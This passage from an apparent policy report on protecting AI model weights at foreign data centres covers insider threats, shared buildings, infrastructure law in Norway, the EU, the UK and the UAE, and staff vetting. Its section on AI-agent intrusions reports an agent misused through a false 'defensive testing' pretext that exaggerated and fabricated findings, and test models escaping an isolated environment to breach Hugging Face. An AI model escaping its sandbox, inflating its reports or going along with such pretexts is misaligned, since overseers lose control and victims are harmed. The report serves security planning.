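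The fourth case is unproven. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. If the accusation is true, the engineer was trying to record conversations rather than steal weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a valuable research method. It lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and network security alone cannot stop them.

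A small host would find a hidden microphone only if somebody swept the rooms for one. RAND expects such sweeps at SL3 and above. The simplest protection is to keep sensitive information out of conversations on site. A site that only serves finished models needs no researchers, and its staff do not need to know how the model was trained.

### The tenant in the next rack

Many data centres rent space to several companies at once, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that this gives Chinese intelligence an easy way to reach American models. By their account, Chinese and American technology companies end up in the same buildings because both are expanding in Southeast Asia, where empty space is scarce. China's intelligence laws can compel a Chinese tenant to help the state. The tenant has a legitimate reason to enter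 the building, and short-term contractors swap servers there all the time. A spy among these contractors could hide a device near an American company's racks or replace a component with one that sends information elsewhere. The American company may never learn who the other tenants are, because landlords rarely advertise it.

Shah is a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and each step of the argument is plausible. But the article cites no case of a tenant stealing weights from a neighbour, or trying to, and its scenario of an American company training its best model a few inches from a Chinese server is hypothetical. Its nearest example is a Chinese-owned data facility near a missile base in Wyoming, which the American government closed in 2024 because it feared surveillance of the base. The article's main statistic also weakens its argument. Colocation accounts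 for more than 90 percent of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so most capacity is in buildings with a single occupant, probably including the largest AI sites.

A thief near a server rack is more likely to steal encryption keys or passwords, or to replace a component, than to capture the model from the server's radio signals. If a hidden receiver could pick up 1,000 bits per second from those signals, it would take a quarter of a second to capture a 256-bit key and about 500 years to capture a 2-terabyte model.

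Sharing also affects the other two harms. A component that a neighbour has altered could change what the model does as well as leak data. Tenants usually share power and cooling too, and flaws in the software that manages those systems could let one tenant disrupt the others.

The precautions are cheap compared with a gigawatt of chips. The developer can rent a whole building, or at least a hall with its own entrance, network room and maintenance staff. If it has to share, it should see the list of tenants before it signs and be able to leave if the list changes. A US rule of January 2025 would have required companies to keep weights and other companies' data on separate servers, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. The question of who shares the building is most pressing in Johor, where several operators rent to customers they do not name. The UAE-US AI Campus is large enough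 for separate buildings, though these may still share guards and contractors.

### Intrusions by AI agents

Until 2025 hackers used AI mostly for help with particular tasks, such as writing convincing emails. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The group told the model that the work was defensive testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model found weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and sorted what it stole, doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check them.

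Progress since then has been quick. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model could finish its simulated attack on a company, although the best got more than halfway, at about £65 per attempt. Another simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, completed it in one of ten.

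An attacker can keep using Kimi K3 whatever its developer or any government decides. If each attempt cost £65 and one in ten succeeded, a break-in would cost £650 on average. This figure is only an illustration, because the price and the success rate come from different tests, and the network in the July test was weakly defended. Woodward and Rogoyski also stress that real campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Where an organisation has fixed these, AI does not yet create a way in.

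In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. According to DW, Hugging Face described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. Since OpenAI overlooked what its own agents were doing for weeks, a regional operator in Norway could easily fail to notice agents run by someone else.

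#### What this does to the 2024 security levels

RAND defined its classes of attacker by people, time and money. An OC2 attack took one capable professional a few weeks and up to $10,000, while an OC3 attack took ten experienced professionals several months and up to $1 million. One person with a team of AI agents may now be able to do some of what the ten did. The classes still make sense, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used five classes of attacker again in July 2026, but who belongs in each class has changed. A site that meets SL2 can no longer assume it is safe from a single professional.

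States gain less skill from AI, since they already employed experts, but it lets them run more operations. A spy agency with a limited number of good teams had to choose its targets, and in 2024 it might have passed over a half-finished data centre in northern Norway. Now it can leave AI agents probing the site for months at little cost.

Measures that physically limit what an attacker can do remain effective against AI agents. A hardware limit on egress constrains an agent as much as a person, and an agent cannot pick a lock. Measures that depend on people reading alerts have become less effective, because the attack may be over before anyone reads them. A reasonable rule of thumb is to treat every remote attacker as one class stronger than RAND did, so that a site built to SL3 gets the network protections of SL4. The requirements for walls and guards can stay the same.

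Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse the attack in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. It then used an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines.

A foreign operator has an extra reason to prepare such a fallback. In June 2026 the American government required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. A Norwegian security team relying on those models would have lost access overnight, while a hacker using an open-weight model would have been unaffected. The operator should therefore have an open-weight model installed and tested before it needs one. NSM had recorded no offensive use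 of AI in Norway by October, but this is only mildly reassuring because such attacks can be hard to recognise.

### Which attackers gain from a peripheral site

Putting weights abroad makes some attackers much stronger and leaves others where they were.

| Attacker | Change compared with a site in the home state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers working remotely, for a state or for money | Small | They can attack from anywhere, though each extra company involved gives them another way in |
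| Companies that distil the model | None | They only need to send it questions |
| Spies among the developer's own staff at home | Small | They already have access; a new site adds systems for them to misuse |
| Guards, technicians and contractors at the site | Large | They can touch the machines, and the developer neither hires nor supervises them |
| Other tenants of the building | Large if it is shared, none if it is not | Their visits need no excuse |
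| Foreign agents in the host country | Depends on the host | A small security service may be good, but it can follow fewer people |
| The host state, or a partner it lets in | Very large | It controls the police, the permits and sometimes the operator |

Most of the hackers behind the tripling of cyberattacks in Norway could attack a data centre in Texas just as well, so the increase gives a developer little reason to avoid Norway. A developer can have equally good network security in any country, provided that the operator's and the landlord's systems meet the same standard.

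A developer that hosts model weights abroad relies on the host country to investigate and try suspected spies. In Texas, the FBI can investigate a suspicious technician, and American courts can try him. In Narvik, Norway would be responsible for both. It has caught spies before but has far fewer officers to look for them. In Abu Dhabi, the responsible state's national security adviser controls the company that employs the technician. A developer choosing between Narvik and Abu Dhabi should ask each government how many officers would be responsible for the site, and whether any of them has ever investigated a data centre.

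## Checking whether the host's infrastructure protection law covers the site

An intelligence officer in northern Norway has little reason to spend time on a new data centre unless the state has decided it is important. Most states make such decisions under an infrastructure protection law, which gives the operators of important sites extra duties and usually some help. The decision to put a site or company under the law is called designation. Legislators wrote these laws mostly for power stations, waterworks and telephone exchanges, where the main danger is that they stop working.

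### Six questions to ask

A developer can ask the same six questions about any host's law.

1. Can the state designate a site whose customers are mostly foreign? If the test is how many of the host's own people would suffer from an outage, a site that serves only foreigners will fail it.
2. Does the law protect secrecy, or only continuity of service? Somebody who copies a model interrupts nothing.
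3. What must the operator do? A duty to have "appropriate" security could mean SL2 to the operator and SL4 to the developer.
4. What must the state do? The most useful answers are who sends armed guards, and within how many minutes.
5. Who inspects the site? A telecoms inspector will know what to ask about generators, but may never have looked for a hidden device in a server rack.
6. What are the penalties? An operator may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

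It is also worth checking which company has to perform each duty, because at Narvik the building, the software and the weights may belong to three different companies.

### Norway's rules for every data centre

Since January 2025, Norway has regulated data centres under its Electronic Communications Act. *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024), a regulation from the digitalisation ministry, applies to companies that sell data centre services and to anyone who runs a data centre with more than 0.5 megawatts of subscribed power. At 230 megawatts, Narvik is covered regardless of its customers' nationality.

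The operator has to assess its risks, combine barriers with detection and response, hold emergency drills and make sure its contractors follow the same rules. Its security plans have to protect confidentiality and integrity as well as availability, so on paper the regulation covers theft and tampering too. The regulation doesn't specify how strong these measures must be, so a site built to SL2 could probably comply.

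The plans must also include backups and redundancy, so an inspector with a checklist might criticise a site that has no local backup of the weights. A second copy would mainly help a thief, and the developer should record that as the reason for not keeping one.

#### What the authorities know about the customers

Norway's data centre register listed 79 data centres by November 2025, according to the digitalisation minister's letter in Stortinget's *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre* (2025). On the registration form, operators state which Norwegian public bodies are customers and how much of the power goes to mining cryptocurrency. The form has no question about foreign customers or what they store on the machines.

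Since 1 July 2026, data centre companies have also had to be able to give customer information to the authorities (Sævold, 2026, *Skjerper sikkerhetskrav*). *Høringsnotat om endringer i datasenterforskriften*, a consultation paper from January 2025, set out the ministry's plans. Responding to a ministry proposal that March, Nasjonal sikkerhetsmyndighet (NSM, 2025) wanted the state to know who the customers are at each layer of a data centre, and the total value of what the centre holds. That would make a real difference at Narvik, where Nscale will name Microsoft if an official asks for its customers, and the official would have to ask Microsoft to find out about OpenAI.

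The minister opposed publishing customers' names because doing so could make a data centre a target for espionage or, at worst, sabotage. That is a good reason not to publish a list, but the police and the security services still need to know who the customers are.

#### Inspections, fines and emergency orders

The communications authority, Nkom, enforces the regulation. It can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense and impose fines of up to 5 percent of the company's turnover in the last financial year. The maximum fine may therefore be close to nothing for a new company. If the company that runs Narvik has no sales until the site opens in 2027, its maximum fine in the first year could be zero. Nkom describes better data centre security as particularly important in its risk report for 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Nkom annual risk and vulnerability report highlights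 data centre sector*.

Nkom also has two emergency powers that could affect a foreign developer. After an outage, it can tell operators to restore important Norwegian users first, so an American company might have to wait until a hospital's service is restored. In a crisis, it can also order operators to run their services with staff and technical systems in Norway. A model that gets its keys from a server in the United States could not meet that requirement. The order might cover only the operator's own work, such as power and cooling, but the developer should ask Nkom to confirm this before a crisis.

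### Norway's Security Act

The stronger law is the Security Act, in force since 2019 and available in English as the Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Act relating to national security (Security Act)* (2018). The Act covers public bodies automatically, but it generally covers a private company only after a decision by a ministry or NSM, or when the company supplies a covered body and the work involves classified information or critical sites.

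The decision starts from a list of national security interests. These are Norway's sovereignty, territory and democracy, together with general security interests related to:

- the highest state bodies
- defence and emergency preparedness
- relations with other states and international organisations
- economic stability and freedom of action
- the basic functions of society and the basic security of the population

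The ministries then identify "fundamental national functions", meaning activities whose loss would affect the state's ability to protect those interests. A ministry must apply the Act to any company that is vital to such a function or handles classified information. Separately, it can classify a particular building or network as important, critical or highly critical. A company can therefore be subject to the Act even if one of its sites has no classification.

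The English translation does not yet include the 2023 amendments to the sections on designation. The amendments appear to let a ministry apply the Act to a company that matters directly to a national security interest, without having to link the company to a national function. This could decide whether the Act covers a site like the one in Narvik, so the developer should have a Norwegian lawyer check the current text.

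#### Data centre capacity as a national function

The Norwegian government published a data centre strategy in June 2025. According to its introduction, the function the government has identified is the ability to maintain data storage and processing capacity in Norway. The chapter *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway* adds that the Security Act already covers some data centres and that the government will assess others.

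This wording helps a site like Narvik, because 230 megawatts of AI chips are processing capacity in Norway. A ministry could argue that losing them would damage the function, whoever the customers were. The argument is weaker if no Norwegian body uses the chips, since the state could protect its interests just as well without them. The argument also doesn't cover theft, because copying the weights leaves Norway's processing capacity unchanged.

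#### Who is under the Act

Green Mountain appears to be the only data centre company that a minister has publicly named. In July 2023 the minister responsible said he would put it under the Act, after a review of its plan to build data centres near Hamar for TikTok alone. The government found no grounds for stopping the deal. Green Mountain's chief executive said it would be the first data centre company in Norway under the Act, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Green Mountain gets green light for TikTok data center from Norwegian govt*. In December 2025 the minister's letter mentioned "some" operators without naming them, and there is no public sign that the company running Narvik is one of them.

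The Green Mountain case shows that building a site for one foreign customer does not rule out designation, but it is a weak precedent for protecting model weights. Green Mountain also runs a data centre near Stavanger that handles more internet exchange traffic than any other place in Norway outside Oslo, which may have influenced the ministry's decision. The review also considered whether TikTok was a risk to Norway, not whether Norway should protect TikTok's secrets.

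#### Continuity and secrecy

The Act has separate rules for places and for information. A building is nationally critical if damaging it, seizing it or reducing its ability to operate could harm a national function. A fire at Narvik could meet this test, but a technician who copied the weights onto a drive would not affect the building's operation.

The rule for information is much better for a developer. Information is nationally critical if national security interests may suffer when it reaches unauthorised people or is lost, altered or made unavailable, and the company holding it must guard against each of these. Those interests include relations with other states, and the test doesn't require that a national function stop working. If a ministry accepted that a theft from Narvik could harm those interests, the Act would protect the weights fairly well.

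This status might have a drawback for the developer, because NSM has a right to unhindered access to nationally critical information when its tasks require it, and that would include model weights. The developer would then also have to keep the host's agency away from the readable weights.

#### What the operator and the state have to do

A company subject to the Act must carry out regular risk assessments, which must also cover the companies it depends on, and test its security measures in exercises. It must monitor its critical information systems continuously and tell NSM immediately if it is attacked or reasonably suspects an attack. The cost of each security measure must be proportionate to its benefit. Since the Act is meant to protect Norway's interests, an operator could object to paying for expensive shielding that mainly benefited an American company.

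In return, the state mostly provides information and advice. NSM arranges for companies to receive threat assessments, and Green Mountain expected to see classified ones. On request, NSM will also try to break into a company's critical site or systems and report the results. This may be the Act's most useful service for a developer, because few private testers could imitate a foreign intelligence service as well. NSM can also search rooms for hidden microphones, but only to protect classified information, and commercial model weights are not normally classified.

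The Act does not guarantee guards, but leaves the use of security forces to regulations. It also sets no response time, while the SL5 draft requires guards to arrive within five or 15 minutes. A developer that wants these guarantees will have to ask the local police and the armed forces for them.

NSM supervises companies under the Security Act, although a ministry can pass this task to a sector's regulator. Nkom already oversees compliance with the Act in the communications sector, so it could inspect Narvik under both laws. Inspectors normally give written notice, but can arrive without it when security requires. They can order improvements, impose a fine that grows until the company complies, or impose a fixed fine, for which the Act sets no maximum. Under the original text, individuals who broke the main security duties, even through negligence, could go to prison for up to six months,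 but Parliament has since amended that section.

#### The plans for licences

In December 2025 the digitalisation minister told parliament that licences for data centres would create unnecessary uncertainty. Eleven months later, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026) announced that the government aimed to introduce them. The main reason was pressure on electricity supplies, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026).

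On 3 December 2026, five parties with a majority in Norway's parliament agreed on a national plan for data centres and a study of a permit scheme. Teige (2026) reports in *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans* that the study should be finished before a pause in new grid reservations ends in August 2027, and that sites with technical approval can still connect in the meantime. Parliament provisionally scheduled the debate for 11 December. Holm (2026) complains in *Now the Norwegian Parliament Wants to Regulate Data Centres* that municipalities and the state have long had the legal tools to regulate data centres and chose not to use them.

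A licence could be a good place to specify which models a site may hold. But the debate is about electricity prices and benefits to Norwegian society, and officials drafting criteria for those purposes are unlikely to consider model weights unless asked. Narvik may also be too far along for a new licence to apply.

### The European Union

The EU has one directive on physical threats to infrastructure and another on cybersecurity. Member states must write both into their own law.

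The Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 deals with sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. Companies that a member state identifies as critical must assess these risks and protect their premises, for example with fences, detection equipment and access controls. The directive lists data centre services, and member states had until July 2026 to identify the critical companies.

Article 8 then exempts digital infrastructure, along with banks and financial markets, from nearly all of it. The chapters on companies' duties, supervision and penalties do not apply to data centres, and neither do the special rules for companies that serve six or more member states. The state still has to identify critical data centre companies, include them in its risk assessment and offer them support such as guidance and exercises. It can also impose stricter rules of its own.

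#### What is left of physical protection

The EU made this exemption because the other directive, NIS2, already covers data centres. NIS2 requires companies to protect their networks and computer systems, and the physical surroundings of those systems, against all kinds of hazards. Under a 2024 implementing regulation, data centre companies must set up a secure perimeter, control who enters and monitor the premises for intruders. If physical access to the data centre is compromised, the company must treat this as a significant incident and send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

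Article 8 therefore removes less physical protection than it seems to. It doesn't deprive the site of government guards, because neither directive obliges a government to post them. The exemption matters more for which authority supervises the site's physical security. Cybersecurity authorities enforce NIS2, and their inspectors may be better at reading network logs than at spotting physical weaknesses, such as a delivery door that doesn't lock.

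Secrecy is better covered. NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a theft of weights is an incident even if no customer notices it.

#### Gaps in NIS2

A data centre company falls under the authorities of the EU country where it has its main establishment, which is usually where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. If a company runs its security from Dublin, Ireland supervises it, even if all its buildings are in Finland. The Finnish authorities can assist the Irish ones, but both may lack detailed knowledge of the site.

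Each company is also responsible only for the systems it uses for its own work or services. The landlord has to secure the building's doors and cooling controls, and a cloud company that rents the building has to secure its servers. The directive may not cover an AI developer that rents those servers, because training a model is not on its list of services. Somebody has to check that every part of the system has a company responsible for securing it.

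NIS2 also excludes data centres that a company owns and runs only for itself from its definition of a data centre service. A developer that built its own site in Finland to train models could therefore fall outside the rules for data centres, even though unreleased research weights need the strongest protection. The developer might still be covered for another reason, such as selling cloud services elsewhere in the EU.

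The fines, at least, can be large. For big companies, each member state must set the maximum at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Microsoft's annual revenue of roughly $280 billion, that would be over $5 billion. For a small operator, the maximum could be as low as €10 million, less than the price of many of the machines it looks after.

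#### The 2026 proposals

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 and a new Cybersecurity Act, which would give the EU more power to restrict risky technology suppliers. The NIS2 amendments are mainly meant to make compliance easier, but they would also simplify the rules on jurisdiction. They would not change the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, so Article 8 of that directive would remain.

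Both proposals need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Under the Commission's proposal, member states would then have a year to put the NIS2 amendments into national law, so the operator of a site that opens in early 2027 should plan for the current text of NIS2. The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act, first announced in 2025, also needs this approval and is mainly meant to expand Europe's computing capacity.

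Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its market law, usually some years late. According to Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *The Digital Security Act and the Digital Security Regulations*, Norway's Digital Security Act, in force since October 2025, implements the EU's first cybersecurity directive, from 2016. The EU may amend that directive's successor, NIS2, before Norway adopts it.

### The United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates

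Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, putting them in the same group as power and water. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats, and offered data centres priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating with the emergency services. The designation is a policy status rather than a law, and it imposes no legal duties or fines on operators.

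The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add both. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. Nscale's planned 50-megawatt site at Loughton would qualify regardless of who its customers were. A large training site that a developer ran for its own use, which NIS2 might miss, would also qualify. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, including risks to confidentiality, and report serious incidents within 24 hours. The communications regulator Ofcom would do most of the supervision, and fines could reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The detailed duties depend on further regulations, so a developer should check which parts are in force before relying on them.

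The bill does not provide guards, although Britain already has a specialist armed police force that protects its civil nuclear sites. A large AI data centre has to call the local police like any other business.

The UAE is the opposite case, with strong physical protection but little published law. In 2012 it made a military authority responsible for protecting oil facilities and other critical sites. Its plans for the AI campus include interceptors against drones and missiles, which no European law mentions. National information security rules apply to government bodies and to companies that the authorities consider critical, and they cover confidentiality as well as availability. But the state does not publish a full list of those companies, and outsiders cannot easily find out how often it inspects them or what happens to those that fail. Its published penalties, in a 2021 cybercrime law,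 are mostly for hackers.

The answer about inspection is the most doubtful. An Emirati official who reported a serious weakness at the campus would be criticising a company controlled by the national security adviser. An American developer would have no way to tell whether the inspection was thorough.

### Whether these laws protect other people's secrets

Infrastructure protection laws cover the services that the host's own society depends on. The host state loses least if model weights are stolen, so Norwegian officials may apply their law correctly and still conclude that the Narvik data centre is unimportant.

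Norwegians' discussion of their own rules provides good evidence for this criticism. The Norwegian Government justified regulating data centres on the grounds that a loss of service could disrupt the many organisations that depend on them, including those behind national functions. When the government consulted on the rules, the operator Northern Data argued that they were aimed only at data centres that provide critical services. Simen Bakke, an information security adviser in the police's IT service, thinks that how critical a data centre is should depend on its services to society rather than on the infrastructure itself (Resvoll, 2026, *Vil ikke stemple alle datasentre som kritisk infrastruktur*). In an earlier reply to Stortinget, Norway's parliament, the minister said that the existing rules covered the country's present security needs, and referred to digital services that are important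 to society.

Bakke's view makes sense for police and security services that are short of people, because calling every data centre critical doesn't help them decide where to send staff. But a ranking based on services to Norwegians would put a hospital's small server room far above the Narvik site, even if a foreign intelligence service was trying to get into Narvik and had no interest in the hospital.

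#### The best reply

The basic rules in Norway's data centre regulation, NIS2 and the British bill apply to data centre companies mainly because of their size and business, regardless of who their customers are. Northern Data's narrow reading therefore does not match the regulation Norway adopted. An operator in any of these countries can't ignore confidentiality just because the secrets belong to foreigners.

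The Security Act also has room for a broader view of Norway's interests. A ministry could reason as follows:

1. The Act protects Norway's security interests in its relations with other states.
2. The United States is Norway's most important ally, and treats frontier models as a matter of national security. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of them.
3. If Russia stole such a model from Narvik, the United States might share less technology or intelligence with Norway.
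4. The theft could therefore harm a national security interest, which makes the weights nationally critical information.
5. The company that holds them should be under the Act and has to protect them from theft and tampering.

The government's documents support some of this. The June 2025 strategy recognises that allies may want their critical data services delivered from Norway. In the December 2025 letter, the minister wrote that hosting critical infrastructure for some of the world's largest companies makes Norway an important part of the global technology supply chain.

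Step 3 is the weakest. The Act refers to general security interests related to foreign relations, and an embarrassing theft from a private company might not be serious enough to qualify. Step 5 is also difficult because, in the version of the Act translated into English, a ministry can designate a company on these grounds only if the company is vital to a national function. The 2023 amendments may have fixed this. The clause on economic stability is less useful than the one on foreign relations. Narvik is a large investment, but Norway has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds and would remain economically stable without the investment.

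If the American government classified the weights and sent them under a security agreement between the two countries, there would be little need to argue about whether the Act applies, because a Norwegian company that handled them would have to come under it. But everyone with access would need authorisation and usually a clearance, and NSM would have to approve the encryption, which would make it impossible to run a commercial chatbot.

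#### How far the reply goes

The reply shows that Norway could protect foreign weights under its present law. There is no public sign that it has done so, and a developer needs a decision rather than a good legal argument. The argument is also weaker elsewhere. The British definition of critical infrastructure includes assets whose compromise would significantly affect national security, which officials could read as covering a stolen model. The EU's rules on critical companies cover essential services and have no clause on relations with allies.

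Norwegian dependence on the site may also grow. The minister expects Norwegian and European customers to buy computing power at Narvik through Microsoft, which according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* will rent the chips from 2027. If ministries and hospitals rely on those chips, designation would be easy to justify. But its purpose would be to keep the service running, and the operator could meet its new duties without protecting the weights any better against theft.

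A developer should therefore ask for a decision on secrecy early. NSM is probably the best place to start, because it can propose a designation on its own initiative and, if the responsible ministry refuses, take the matter to the ministry in charge of civilian security as a whole. This is especially so if the American government joins the developer in making the request. The request should state in confidence which models the site will hold, because officials who think the site is for ordinary cloud computing will decide as they would for any other data centre.

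### The six answers compared

| Question | Norway | European Union | United Kingdom | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a site with mostly foreign customers be covered? | Yes under the data centre rules; possible but untested for weights under the Security Act | Yes, if the company sells data centre services | Yes; the bill goes by megawatts | Probably, if the state considers the site critical |
| Is secrecy protected? | Yes in the data centre rules; under the Security Act, only if the weights count as critical information | Yes, under NIS2 | Not by the 2024 status; yes under the bill | Yes, in the information security rules |
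| What must the operator do? | Assess risks, secure the site, hold drills, report incidents | Protect its systems and their surroundings, report within 24 hours | Nothing under the 2024 status; similar duties to NIS2 under the bill | Follow national security standards, if the state considers it critical |
| What must the state do? | Share threat information with designated companies; no guards or response time in the Act | Assess risks and support critical companies; no guards or response time | Offers advice and coordination; no guards or response time | Military protection of critical sites; no public response time |
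| Who inspects? | Nkom, and NSM under the Security Act | The cybersecurity authority, possibly in another member state | Mainly Ofcom, under the bill | State security bodies; independence from G42 doubtful |
| What are the penalties? | Up to 5 percent of turnover; under the Security Act, fines with no stated maximum, and possible prison | For large companies, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover | None under the 2024 status; up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover under the bill | Prison and fines for hackers; unclear for operators |

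## Vetting staff, owners and suppliers

The developer does not hire the guards, cleaners and repair crews at a site abroad, and may never meet them. The operator may say it has checked them all, but a check can range from a phone call to a former employer to a search of the security service's files.

### Background checks and security clearances

An employer running a background check can confirm a candidate's identity and diplomas, call references and, for some jobs, look at credit records. The state decides whether to grant a security clearance, and it can also search police and intelligence files. A candidate who had twice met a Russian intelligence officer could therefore pass an employer's check even if the security service had a record of both meetings.

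A private operator usually cannot request a security clearance for its staff. In Norway, a company under the Security Act can request one for people who need it, including its suppliers' employees, according to Nasjonal sikkerhetsmyndighet's guide, *Veileder i personellsikkerhet*. The company running the Narvik site cannot do so unless it comes under the Act. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes a similar limit in the United States, where every applicant needs a sponsor and a job that involves classified information.

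Data protection law restricts the checks an employer can make itself. Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Norway also applies, a company may process criminal records only under official control or where a law permits it. Norwegian police issue record certificates only for purposes named in a law or regulation. The operator should ask Nkom whether any such rule covers data centre technicians. If none does, the operator could unknowingly hire someone convicted of industrial espionage.

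Article 14 of the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive lets critical companies request background checks on people in sensitive roles or with access to their premises and control systems, including job applicants. The check confirms the person's identity and looks for relevant convictions. But Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from the chapter containing Article 14, so data centres are not covered unless a member state extends the provision to them. The 2024 regulation under NIS2 requires data centre companies to verify the backgrounds of people in sensitive roles where feasible, but it does not give them access to police registers.

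### Norwegian clearance, step by step

Norway has two main kinds of clearance. A security clearance gives access to classified information, and an access clearance gives access to places the state has classified as critical. Commercial weights are not normally classified, so technicians at Narvik would need access clearance. Classifying the weights at Norway's lowest secrecy level would not help, because that level requires only the employer's authorisation, as Stortinget's *Innst. 142 L (2025–2026)* points out.

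1. A ministry decides that people need access clearance to enter all or part of the site. It may do this only if no other suitable measure would be enough.
2. The company asks for clearance for a named person and explains why that person needs it. In 2025 the civil clearance authority sent back 790 requests, many of them incomplete.
3. The person fills in a form and consents to the checks.
4. NSM collects records from the police, PST, the tax office and other registers. If the site could be a target for another state, these include immigration, property and debt records. They must go back five years for an access clearance and ten for a security clearance.
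5. The authority considers whether there is reasonable doubt about the person's reliability, loyalty or judgement. If it is unsure, it holds an interview.
6. It grants the clearance, grants it with conditions or refuses it. After a refusal it can bar a new application for up to five years.
7. The employer holds its own interview before letting the person in. In March 2026 parliament voted to make people disclose relevant facts about themselves to the employer at this stage (Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 32 (2025–2026)*).

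An applicant's time abroad complicates the fourth step. Norway can normally get foreign records only from states with which it has security cooperation. If it can't get them, the applicant can offer diplomas, tax papers or references that the authority can easily verify.

Foreign ties do not automatically rule anyone out. The authority considers citizenship, relatives, friends, money, contacts with foreign officials and NSM's assessment of the country concerned. For foreign citizens, it also weighs their ties to Norway and must consider granting a clearance limited to one job. The engineers' union NITO says in *Endringer i sikkerhetsloven § 8-4 om avgjørelse av sikkerhetsklarering* that the authority largely judges such cases by rote. NITO mostly sees the cases in which members need help, so its impression may be too negative. A proposal to clarify the legal test was still pending in February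 2026, according to Tekna's *Innspill til høring om endringer i sikkerhetslovens og klareringsforskriften* (2026).

The applicant has three weeks to appeal. The authority reconsiders the case, and NSM makes the final decision. In 2025 the authority upheld 42 of the 47 decisions it reconsidered. Parliament's justice committee called the right of appeal inadequate in May 2026 and asked the government to consider an independent appeal system and shorter waits (Stortinget's *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Endringer i sikkerhetsloven (organisering av klareringsmyndigheten)*). A clearance lasts up to five years, and NSM recommends starting the renewal six months before it expires.

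#### Current waiting times

According to Sivil klareringsmyndighet's *Årsrapport 2025*, a security clearance took 55 days on average in 2025 and an access clearance took 79. Ordinary access cases averaged 38 days, while those that needed more information or an interview averaged 257. These averages imply that about 19 percent of access cases were in the slower group. Foreign ties combined with gaps in a person's history are a common cause of delay, so a site that recruits technicians from several countries should expect a higher proportion of slow cases.

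Norway's security clearances are not slow by American standards. In the United States, even the fastest 90 percent of industry cases took 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 for Top Secret in early fiscal 2026 (ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026)). But the Norwegian authority had about 1,900 unfinished cases at the end of 2025 and doubted it could cut waiting times further in 2026.

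It is also about to merge with its military counterpart. Parliament voted in June 2026 to allow this (Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 81 (2025–2026)*), and the consultation letter *Endringer i sikkerhetsloven § 8-16 og klareringsforskriften § 1* gave 1 January 2027 as the target date. The merger may eventually speed up clearances, but it could easily slow them down in the first months, when Narvik would be applying.

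### The SL5 draft's five tiers

The SL5 draft has the developer do the vetting itself. Thiergart and colleagues put every position in one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a long form modelled on the one used for American security clearances. For the top two levels, the developer also interviews the candidate and their references.

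Staff accept stricter obligations at higher levels. Those at the lowest level sign a nondisclosure agreement. At SenL-3, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also report travel, and at SenL-5 some restrictions continue after they leave.

| | Ordinary employer's check | SL5 draft, top tier | Norwegian access clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Employer | Developer | Clearance authority |
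| Police and intelligence files | Mostly closed | Only what a private company may lawfully see | Open to the state |
| Repeated | Often never | Every 13 months | At least every five years |
| Who can ask for it | Any employer | Any developer | A company under the Security Act |

Only SenL-5 staff may go unescorted into the area that holds the weights, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everybody else, including SenL-4 employees, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two people must also approve operations on the weights.

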